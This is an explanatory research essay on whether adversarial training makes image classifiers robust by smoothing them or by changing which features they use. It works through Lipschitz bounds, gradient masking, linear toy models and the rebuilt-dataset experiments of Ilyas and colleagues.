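# Does adversarial robustness come from smoothing or from a change in learned features?

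## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a function, nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture, returns a score for each possible label, and predicts the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount to make the classifier get it wrong. For example, an ordinarily trained network correctly labels a photograph of a horse from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Someone who knows the network's weights can then shift each colour value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which most people would not notice, and make the network label the picture "truck". Random noise of the same size hardly ever has this effect.

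*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery of adversarial examples to two independent research groups. From the start, one group, led by Christian Szegedy, tentatively attributed them to the layers of a deep network, which can enormously amplify a small change in the input.

Adversarial training makes networks less fragile by training them on inputs perturbed to harm their predictions as much as possible. The resulting networks keep most of their correct predictions under such attacks. Researchers disagree about why this works. Some think the networks become smoother, so that any small change to the input changes their scores less. Others think the networks learn to rely on different patterns in the data, which a small change cannot erase.

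### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its average loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Adversarial training puts an opponent inside that average:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is a training image, y its label, E the average over the data, and δ the perturbation. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no colour value may change by more than ε; under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε. The inner maximum finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget, and the outer minimum trains the network against it.

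Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random perturbation and computes how the loss changes with each colour value. It moves every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result to keep it within the budget, and repeats. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) follows a recipe for CIFAR-10 in which ε is 8/255 and the attack takes ten steps of 2/255. Each training iteration then takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Ten steps may miss the worst perturbation, so adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, and researchers have to measure how robust the trained network is.

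They measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The exact figure can't be computed in practice, for the same reason as before. An attack can only show that a prediction fails, so the share of images still classified correctly after an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives too high a bound. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard to make these bounds comparable. It uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and differ in the loss they increase. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a given wrong label, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches without using gradients.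 The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best networks on RobustBench reach 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. Those two networks classify 93.6% and 78.8% of unperturbed images correctly, whereas the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% and 91%. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and later work has not beaten the top scores. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, report 72.03% and 56.42% for their best networks, and they note that every competitive model on RobustBench relies on adversarial training. Both leading entries also use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the internal activations of an adversarially trained network. This step could be described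 as smoothing or as discarding weak features, and it is not obvious that the two descriptions conflict.

Perfect robustness is probably unachievable at these perturbation budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, regardless of how much compute is used. In a small study, they found that human accuracy on the attacked images was also near 90%, because about a tenth of those images no longer look like their original label.

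### Slope, margin and a guarantee

The smoothing view rests on a short mathematical argument. Let g(x) be the gap between the scores of the predicted class and the runner-up. The margin, m, is the value of g at the image being attacked. To change the label, an attacker must reduce this gap to zero.

The input gradient of g, which lists its derivative with respect to each colour value, shows how fast the gap can fall. Many small entries can add up to a large effect. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. Suppose these are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and every entry of the gradient has size 0.05. If the attacker moves each value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the gap, the gap falls by about 4.8. Noise has much less effect than an attack because, when the signs of the same moves are random, their effects mostly cancel and the gap typically changes by less than 0.1.

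The gradient describes the slope at one point only. The Lipschitz constant L covers a region: it is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points there. Where g is differentiable, L is the largest size that the gradient reaches in the region. (For an ℓ∞ budget, "size" means the sum of the absolute values of the entries, as in the example.) Now let L be the Lipschitz constant of g in a ball around x, and let δ be a perturbation inside that ball. By the definition of L,

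g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖ = m − L‖δ‖

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ < m/L. So no perturbation shorter than m/L changes the label, provided that the ball is at least that large. With more than two classes the argument runs once for each rival class. At the CIFAR-10 budget, an image with a margin of 2 is safe if L is below about 64.

Papers state the same result with different constants because they define L differently. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, let L bound each class score separately. The top class's score can then fall while the runner-up's rises, so the safe radius is m/(2L). Brau and colleagues let L bound the whole vector of scores, which gives m/(√2·L) for ℓ2 perturbations.

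Only the ratio of m to L matters here, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both by ten without changing any prediction. A small gradient or a large margin alone is therefore not evidence of robustness. A large ratio is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, since a network can be steep and still robust if the steep directions do not lead towards another class.

Any two-class classifier, however it was produced, can have its score replaced by the signed distance to its decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The new score gives the same labels and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its absolute value at an image is the distance that an attacker has to cover. Every robust classifier therefore has a smooth description. We would expect robust networks to tend to look smooth, as they do, so their smoothness is little evidence of what made them robust.

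### Three meanings of "smooth"

Authors use the word for at least three properties, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the others.

The property in the guarantee is a small first derivative, which means the scores change little when the input changes little. "Smoothing" refers to this property below, unless the text says otherwise.

A second property is low curvature, meaning that the gradient changes slowly from one point to the next. A linear function with huge weights is steep but has no curvature, while a fine ripple of tiny height can have high curvature even though its slope stays small, because the slope keeps reversing direction. When curvature is low, the gradient at one point can be used to estimate reliably how the function changes some distance away. This helps anyone predicting the effect of a perturbation, including an attacker.

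"Smoothing" can also refer to the activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions that a network applies between its layers. The most common, ReLU, has a kink at zero. Alternatives such as SiLU, which Bartoldson and colleagues use throughout, are differentiable everywhere. But ReLU never amplifies a change in its input despite its kink, and a network with differentiable activations can be arbitrarily steep if its weights are large.

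### What each view predicts

Yang and colleagues argue for smoothness. They measured how far apart images of different classes lie in standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels differs by 0.212 in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. Given such separation, they constructed an accurate and robust classifier that measures the distance from the input to the nearest example of each class and chooses the closest class. These distances change slowly as the input changes, so a perturbation within the budget cannot change the prediction for the separated images. This shows that a smooth and accurate classifier exists, but experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks become robust in this way.

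If smoothing is the mechanism, any method that lowers a network's sensitivity should improve robustness, whether it penalizes the gradient, averages over noise or constrains the weights. Two networks that are equally smooth relative to their margins should also be about equally robust. This second prediction is weaker than it looks, because the more exactly one measures L over the whole region the attacker can reach, the closer the prediction comes to restating the guarantee. Agreement between smoothness and robustness is therefore expected on either view, and a failure to agree would be more informative.

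*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to features in the data. It defines a feature as any function of the input that a classifier can use as evidence for a label. Robust features still predict the label after the worst allowed perturbation, while non-robust features predict it only on unperturbed images. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so networks learn both kinds, and an attacker can cause errors by manipulating the non-robust ones. On this account, adversarial training works because it penalizes reliance on non-robust features.

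If this explanation is right, ordinary training on data without non-robust features should produce a robust network, even with no attacker and no smoothness term. Smoothing that doesn't change which features a network uses should not make it robust. Ilyas and colleagues grant that adversarial vulnerability can have other sources, and they cite adversarial examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that don't exploit non-robust features.

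A third possibility is that a change in features increases both smoothness and robustness. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, so that its gradient is the same weighted sum of the features' gradients. A non-robust feature is one whose value a tiny perturbation can change a lot, so it must be steep somewhere near the data. A network that stops using such features therefore becomes less steep, even if it wasn't explicitly trained to be smooth.

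This possibility makes the experiments harder to interpret, because smoothing can also change the features. A gradient penalty discourages the network from using steep features, and the easiest way for training to lower the penalty may be to drop them. If the resulting network is robust, the smoothing account predicted that correctly, but so did the account that the penalty works by changing the features. Separating the two requires checking which features the network uses after training, or holding the features fixed while changing the smoothness.

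### Gradient masking

The robustness of smoothing methods is also unusually easy to overestimate. PGD uses the gradient to search for adversarial examples. In gradient masking, the gradient is zero or misleading, so the attack stalls and the network looks robust even though adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget.

A network can be made to look smooth without becoming more robust. For example, we can replace the gap g of a two-class network with tanh(1000·g), which is close to 1 wherever g is clearly positive and close to −1 wherever it is clearly negative. Every label stays the same, so the true robust accuracy does too. But the gradient is now zero to within the computer's precision at almost every test image. Someone who measured slopes only at those images would call the new network extremely smooth, and PGD would hardly move. The network is now very steep in a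 narrow band around the decision boundary, and measuring the Lipschitz constant over the whole region would detect this.

Real cases show warning signs. One is accuracy that stays above 0% when the attacker has an unlimited budget, since such an attacker can replace the picture altogether. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a ballot-reading network that still gave 16% correct answers under one iterative gradient attack at the largest possible budget. Another sign is that an attack without gradients lowers accuracy more than one with gradients, even though the gradient attack has strictly more information to work with. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found this in two published defences, CAAA and SODEF.

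The absence of that sign is weaker evidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with an attack that estimates the gradient from 16 random samples. PGD is more successful on nearly all the models tested, which the paper takes as confirmation that their gradients are sound, but the other attack may do worse only because 16 samples give a poor estimate.

In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues partly address this problem by excluding classifiers that have zero gradients, give random output, or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because such designs often hinder the attack without removing the adversarial examples. For adversarially trained networks, the choice of attack matters fairly little. Bartoldson and colleagues report accuracy only about one point higher under 40 steps of PGD than under AutoAttack. But if a method works by flattening gradients and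 its robust accuracy was measured with PGD alone, the true figure may be far lower.

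## A linear classifier where both explanations can be computed

A linear classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a fixed weight, adds up the results and predicts a label from the sign of the total. The total has the same slope everywhere, and the worst perturbation of a given size has an exact formula, so we don't need to rely on an attack that might miss it. We can therefore calculate both how smooth the classifier is and which features it uses, and check whether one explanation of robustness can hold without the other.

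### Usefulness before and after an attack

The definitions come from Ilyas and colleagues, who state them for two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. They shift and scale every feature f so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Without this step, anyone could make a feature look ten times as useful by multiplying it by ten. They then define:

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ.
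- A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

Below, ρ and γ are the largest values that satisfy the two inequalities. If the classes are equally common, ρ is the correlation between the feature and the label. A negative γ means that under attack the feature points, on average, to the wrong class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still uses both definitions.

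Now take a linear feature f(x) = v·x. A perturbation δ changes it by v·δ, and the attacker wants this change to be as harmful as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best attack moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which costs the feature ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε‖v‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget the cost is ε times the Euclidean length of v. The general name for this measure of v is the dual norm of the attacker's norm, written ‖v‖\*. The cost is the same for every input, so it comes straight out of the average, as Goh (2019) shows in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*:

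γ = ρ − ε‖v‖\*

The dual norm of v is also the Lipschitz constant of f, so a useful linear feature is non-robust exactly when its Lipschitz constant exceeds ρ/ε. The main definition in the feature account therefore includes a smoothness condition. The ratio ρ/‖v‖\* is the largest budget at which the feature keeps any usefulness, and it is an averaged version of the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant in the smoothness guarantee.

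Goh used the formula to look for non-robust features in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. The candidates were the singular vectors of the data, which are the independent patterns along which the pictures vary. Fine-grained patterns were both less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and none was clearly both useful and non-robust. Goh could still build useful, non-robust features by pooling many weak patterns, or by blending a robust, useful feature with a steep, useless one. The second method exposes a flaw in the definition.

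To see the flaw, suppose one feature has usefulness 0.9 and slope 1, and an unrelated feature, on different coordinates, has usefulness 0 and slope 10. The blend 0.8 × the first + 0.6 × the second still has variance 1. Its usefulness is 0.72 and its slope is 6.8, so at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 its γ is about −2. The definition therefore classes the blend as a useful, non-robust feature, even though all of its usefulness comes from the robust feature. To become robust, a classifier that used this blend would only need to drop the useless part, and "smoothing" seems the more natural word for that. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such blends, but reply that blends can't explain their experiments with rebuilt training sets, because a network trained on blends would have failed in those experiments.

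### Two classifiers with the same slope

Pooling is the more interesting construction, and it goes back to Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Here is a version with concrete numbers. Each input has 101 coordinates. The first, which I'll call the strong coordinate

One coordinate equals the label y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other 100 are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.2y and variance 1. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.4.

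A single weak coordinate has the right sign only 57.9% of the time. Averaging all 100 cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1, which puts an average of 0.2 two standard deviations from zero, so the mean of the weak coordinates gives the right label 97.7% of the time. The attacker can shift each weak coordinate by 0.4 towards the wrong class, which moves their mean from 0.2y to −0.2y and reduces accuracy to 2.3%. The same attack reduces the strong coordinate from 1 to 0.6 without changing its sign, so a classifier that uses only this coordinate keeps its 95% accuracy.

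These two classifiers are equally smooth in the raw sense. One puts a weight of 1 on a single coordinate and the other puts 1/100 on each of 100 coordinates, so ‖w‖₁ is 1 for both.

Lowering the Lipschitz constant alone wouldn't help either, because rescaling the scores lowers it without changing any decision. If we multiply every score of the fragile classifier by 0.01, its constant drops to 0.01, but its accuracy under attack is still 2.3%. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) took CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, and replaced its labels with random ones. A network built to have a constant of at most 1 reached 99.96% accuracy on those labels after training. Limiting the constant alone evidently does little to restrict where the decision boundary goes. It can still affect training, because the usual losses depend on the scale of the scores.

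To compare the two features fairly, we scale both to unit variance. The mean of the weak coordinates has variance 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05, so we multiply it by 4.47, which increases its slope by the same factor.

| | Strong coordinate | Mean of weak coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy under attack | 95% | 2.3% |
| Raw Lipschitz constant | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness ρ at unit variance | 0.90 | 0.894 |
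| Sensitivity at unit variance | 1 | 4.47 |
| Robust usefulness γ | 0.5 | −0.894 |
| Largest budget with γ ≥ 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The two features are almost equally useful, and the whole difference in γ comes from sensitivity, which seems to support the smoothing view. A single weak coordinate, however, is non-robust because of its low usefulness rather than high sensitivity. At unit variance its usefulness is only 0.196, while its sensitivity is 0.98, slightly below that of the strong coordinate. Pooling multiplies usefulness and sensitivity by the same factor of about 4.6, so the largest budget with γ ≥ 0 stays at 0.2.

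Tsipras and colleagues prove that no function of the weak coordinates, however smooth, can be both very accurate and robust. A shift of 0.4 is twice the mean of a weak coordinate, so it gives the weak coordinates of one class the same distribution as those of the other. A classifier that is more than 95% accurate must follow the weak coordinates in many of the 5% of cases where the strong one is wrong. In the other 95%, the attacker can shift the weak coordinates to create the same disagreement, and following them then gives the wrong answer. A classifier with error rate e therefore has robust accuracy of at most (0.95/0.05)·e = 19e, which is 19% for a classifier that is 99% accurate. The best possible classifier for unperturbed inputs weighs all 101 coordinates by their evidence, and the attack reduces its accuracy from 99.2% to 5.7%.

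A classifier can be robust here only by relying on different coordinates, as the feature view predicts. Yang and colleagues object that the argument for an inevitable loss of accuracy depends on classes that overlap or lie very close together, whereas they found that the classes in standard image datasets are well separated. I think this objection defeats the claim that the loss is inevitable, but not the feature view.

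Ilyas and colleagues describe similar data on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still produces an accurate, fragile one.

### What adversarial training does to the weights

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out adversarial training for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with the loss log(1 + exp(−y·w·x)). The worst perturbation lowers y·w·x by ε‖w‖₁, so there is no need to search for it. Training minimises the average of

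log(1 + exp(−(y·w·x − ε‖w‖₁)))

The attacker has disappeared from the problem, leaving a deduction from the margin equal to the budget times the Lipschitz constant.

This deduction also determines which features the classifier uses. Each unit of weight on any coordinate reduces the margin by ε = 0.4. A unit on the strong coordinate adds 0.9 on average, for a net gain of 0.5. A unit on a weak coordinate adds only 0.2, for a net loss of 0.2, and also adds noise. Removing a noisy term that lowers the margin on average can only lower a convex loss, so the best weight for every weak coordinate is exactly zero. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for the hinge loss, another standard loss for linear classifiers. Which features count as robust depends on the budget. With a budget of 0.1, weight on the weak coordinates would increase the margin on average, and their mean would still give the correct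 label 84.1% of the time under attack.

We can get the same result without an attacker by training on unperturbed inputs and adding a smoothness penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the average logistic loss. For any λ from about 0.03 up to 0.45, the optimum again gives the weak coordinates no weight and keeps the strong one. The penalty treats all coordinates alike, but the strong coordinate reduces the loss more per unit of weight. Once it is in use, giving weight to the weak ones would reduce the loss by less than it adds to the penalty. In this case, smoothing causes robustness by changing the features the classifier uses.

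Adversarial training subtracts its penalty inside the loss, so the effect fades once the classifier is confident, whereas a penalty added to the loss never fades. The difference was large when Goodfellow and colleagues trained a neural network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but a penalty on the absolute weights of the first layer, even with a coefficient of 0.0025, left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data.

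Adversarial training does not always lower a classifier's Lipschitz constant. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate even after every allowed perturbation. It proves that the weights keep growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the Lipschitz constant grows without limit. The direction of the weight vector, however, converges to the one that maximises the smallest margin left after the attack, among weight vectors of a fixed Euclidean length.

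One of their examples has two training points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both of class +1, with a decision boundary through the origin and an attack budget of 1/4. The widest ordinary margin comes from weights in the ratio 2 to 1. But the attacker can reduce the second coordinate of the first point to zero, so the widest robust margin comes from the first coordinate alone. Adversarial training gradually drops the second coordinate while the slope of the score increases.

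Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) found further evidence that robustness comes from selecting features in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*. They calculated the exact performance of linear classifiers when the numbers of coordinates and examples are both very large, with blocks of features that differ in usefulness and robustness. If all the features are of one type, every kind of adversarial training gives the same performance once data are plentiful, so the deduction for sensitivity has no benefit. It does help when there are several types to choose between, and some directions can then be protected without reducing accuracy.

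Tsipras and colleagues also tried the idea on real images, training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, including some whose correlation may be an accident of the sample. The adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a threshold of correlation. A third classifier, trained in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels, was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Its training used no adversarial examples or smoothness penalty, so choosing the features was enough to make it robust. But in a linear model, choosing pixels also changes the ratio of usefulness to slope, so the experiment can't show that features have an effect beyond smoothness.

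### Two Gaussian classes

In the example above, the classifier either uses a coordinate or ignores it. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model in which adversarial training reweights features gradually. The inputs of class y follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The classifier learns μ and Σ and predicts the class from the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ, so a direction with little variation gets a large weight. The attacker perturbs each input within an ℓ2 budget, trying to make it as improbable as possible for its class.

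Their first theorem concerns ordinary training. For a fixed total variance, the damage from an attack is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. Vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances that the data suggest and the distances that limit the attacker. Their second theorem gives the result of adversarial training, for budgets that are not too large. The learned mean is still μ, but the learned covariance becomes

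Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that falls as the budget grows. With no attacker λ is infinite and Σᵣ equals Σ. As λ falls, the identity matrix takes up more of the blend, and the classifier treats every direction as though it varied more than it does.

The effect appears with just two coordinates, the first with mean y and variance 1, and the second with mean 0.2y and variance 0.01. Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 20. With λ = 10, which corresponds to perturbations of length about 0.29, the learned variances are 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 1.46. Accuracy on unperturbed inputs falls from 98.7% to 90.8%, and accuracy under attacks of that length rises from 37% to 78%. The angle between the classifier's gradient and the line joining the two class means shrinks from 76 to 49 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues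 prove in their third theorem that, over the worst choice of means, the robust classifier's gradient lies closer to that line.

The formula for Σᵣ doesn't contain μ, so adversarial training in this model treats a direction the same way however useful it is, even if the classes don't differ along it at all. This is smoothing measured in the attacker's norm, and it causes the shift from one coordinate to the other. Ilyas and colleagues describe the same result as a prior over features. Both descriptions fit the equation, but the model favours the smoothing reading partly because its loss rewards describing the data well rather than labelling it correctly.

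### From weights to feature gradients

Part of this carries over to deep networks, whose last layer is a linear classifier on top of learned features. With a weight w_f for each feature f, the gradient of the score s is again the weighted sum of the features' gradients:

∇s(x) = Σ w_f·∇f(x)

The features now have different slopes at different inputs, but half of the linear result still holds. Let L(x) be the Lipschitz constant of f within the budget around x. The attacker can lower y·f(x) by at most ε·L(x), so averaging over the data gives ρ − γ ≤ ε·E[L(x)]. A non-robust feature has a negative γ, so its average local Lipschitz constant must exceed ρ/ε. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, a non-robust feature with usefulness 0.9 needs an average constant above 28. Dropping such features therefore guarantees a flat score, provided that the remaining features are flat and have moderate weights.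 *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses a related argument to build robust models. Given robust features, the classifier on top of them only needs a reasonably small Lipschitz constant.

The other half fails because a steep nonlinear feature can still be robust. It may be steep only where changes in its value don't change the label. The gradients of several steep features can also cancel in the sum, so a network could become flatter by rebalancing its weights without giving up any feature.

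Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network can be constant near its training points and still give different points different outputs, which a linear model cannot do. For example, we can replace the strong coordinate with a function that equals −1 below −0.6, rises in a straight line, and equals 1 above 0.6. Within the budget of 0.4, the new feature is flat around every input, and its γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It uses the same evidence as before, and its robust accuracy is still 95%. So a network's smoothness can change a good deal without any change in its robustness or in the pattern it relies on.

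Whether the network has changed its features here depends on the definition of "feature". Ilyas and colleagues count every function of the input as a feature, so the flattened coordinate is a new feature, and any smoothing of a feature also counts as a change of features. The feature view risks becoming true by definition unless "feature" means a pattern in the data that someone can identify separately from the network's response to it. Researchers can identify such patterns in small networks with planted features, where they know the patterns in advance.

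Results from linear models also do not always transfer to nonlinear ones. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) shows that a linear classifier can always solve a two-class Gaussian problem, however strong the adversarial corruption during training. Nonlinear classifiers on CIFAR-10 did not have this property.

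## Training sets rebuilt to hold only robust or only non-robust features

Tsipras and colleagues made an ordinary linear classifier of handwritten digits robust by giving it only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. This method doesn't work for photographs, because a deep network's features are complicated functions of all the pixels at once. Ilyas and colleagues instead used trained networks to rewrite the training images, then trained new networks on the rewritten images and tested them on real ones. They trained the new networks in the ordinary way, with no attacker and no smoothness penalty, so any robustness these networks gain has to come from the data.

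### Images rewritten to match a robust network

For this purpose, a network's features are the activations of its penultimate layer, which are the numbers that its final linear classifier adds up. Write g(x) for the list of these activations at image x. Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training image x they then picked another training image at random, whatever its class, and altered it by gradient descent to make

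‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

as small as possible, where x_r is the altered image. After 1,000 steps they put x_r into the new training set with the label of x.

Every feature that the robust network uses should now predict the label about as well as before. Any other feature should keep its value from the starting image, which is unrelated to the label because the starting image was random. This assumes that gradient descent doesn't change the other features. Ilyas and colleagues state this assumption, but they couldn't enforce it because they had no access to those features.

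As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. They also built versions that start from random noise instead of a photograph. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training | Unperturbed | ℓ2 attack, 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, on the robust set | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
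| Ordinary, on the robust set started from noise | 84.10 | 48.27 | 29.40 |
| Ordinary, on the control set | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

Training on the robust set greatly improves robustness at the smaller budget, while training on the control set has no effect. New networks with a different architecture gave the same results, so the images don't merely encode the weights of the network used to make them. But training on the robust set still gives much less robustness than adversarial training, especially at the larger budget. Part of this gap arises because the network is trained on rewritten images and tested on real ones. At a budget of 0.25, the new network's accuracy under attack was 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49% on rewritten images it had never seen, and 48.27% on real images.

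Rewriting the images also changes how steep a network needs to be, so the experiment is not a clean test of the feature view. Suppose the activations have Lipschitz constant L. To move them by a distance D, gradient descent has to move the image by at least D/L. A robust network has a small L relative to the typical distance between the activations of two images, so the starting image has to change a lot. With an ordinary network a slight change is enough, and the images in the control set still look like their starting points. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) noticed in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that the less robust the network, the closer the finished image stays to its starting point.

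In the robust set, the evidence for the label is large in the norm used to limit the attacker, so a new network can fit it with an output that changes slowly as the input changes. The evidence in the control set is small by the same measure, and a network can fit it only if its output changes quickly. Someone who favours smoothing could therefore have predicted both results. The experiment fits best with the possibility that a change of features also makes the network smoother, but it can't separate the effect of the features from the effect of the smoothness.

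### Images relabelled after an attack

The second construction keeps only non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target class, and perturbed the image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm to make an ordinary network assign it to that class. They then labelled the image with the target class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with horses called cats, for example.

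Networks trained on the version with randomly chosen target classes reached 63.3% accuracy on the original test set with its true labels. Accuracy was 43.7% when the target was always the next class in the list. Guessing gives 10%, and training on normal data gives 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet animals into nine classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets, 64.4% with next-class targets and 96.6% with normal training data.

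These networks learned something useful for classifying real photographs, so at least some of the steep directions behind adversarial perturbations must carry information about the label. This rules out the simplest version of the smoothing view, in which fragility is noise that better regularisation would remove without reducing accuracy. Robust networks might still use this information but respond to it less.

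Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-target version on five sets of small medical images, including CT slices, ultrasound and tissue samples. Networks trained only on the relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on the tissue samples (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays (chance is 50%). These figures are averaged over the classes because some classes are much rarer than others. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the same networks had 0% accuracy, while adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74%.

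In the same study, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed tissue samples from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on copies degraded by blur, noise, compression and similar damage. So the non-robust features, which an adversary can flip, also tended to fail under ordinary damage, although the pneumonia images were an exception.

### Did robust features leak in?

In August 2019, the online machine-learning journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), criticizes the random-target experiment. A perturbation towards "cat" may also shift robust features slightly towards "cat", and a network could add up these faint cues over many training images. Goh calculated that robust features can explain at least 23.5% accuracy out of 88%.

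Ilyas and colleagues ran a control that points to leakage of a similar size. They made the perturbations with a robust network, which should supply hardly any useful non-robust features, and a new network trained on the resulting data still reached 25.2% accuracy.

Their main answer to the concern about leakage is the fixed-target version, in which every picture of a given class is labeled as the next class in the list. Robust features therefore strongly predict the wrong class, and a network that had learned to use them would assign each real test image to the next class. The trained network did this for 16.2% of test images and gave the true class for 43.7%. When a robust network supplied the perturbations, the figures were 65.5% and 5.8%. Leakage can't explain the 43.7%, since any use of robust features would have lowered it, but it probably inflates the random-target figures, including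 those for the medical images.

### Adversarial examples that use no shared feature

A second comment in *Distill*, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), addresses how far non-robust features explain adversarial examples. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. The perturbations are designed to push the attacked network towards the target class while keeping a group of separately trained networks on the true class.

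*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment. Networks trained on such images reached 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for the usual kind of perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other sources of vulnerability, and they read Nakkiran's result as support for their claim that attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn similar brittle features. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they credit the comments as a whole with refining their understanding. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, but it remained unclear how common each kind of adversarial example is.

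*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* scores each adversarial image using four extra networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. The score is the change in their average output from the original image to the adversarial one, divided by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation has changed evidence the other networks also use, while a score near 0 means it exploits a quirk of the attacked network, which the paper calls an adversarial bug.

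For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network attacked at 1/255, 64.3% of the successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1. The share was 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at the usual budget of 8/255. PGD therefore often produces bugs at small budgets but rarely at 8/255. Bugs may still exist at 8/255, because PGD follows the gradient and could miss them. The score also depends on the assumption that networks trained alike learn the same features, so a genuine feature that only one of them had learned would count as a bug.

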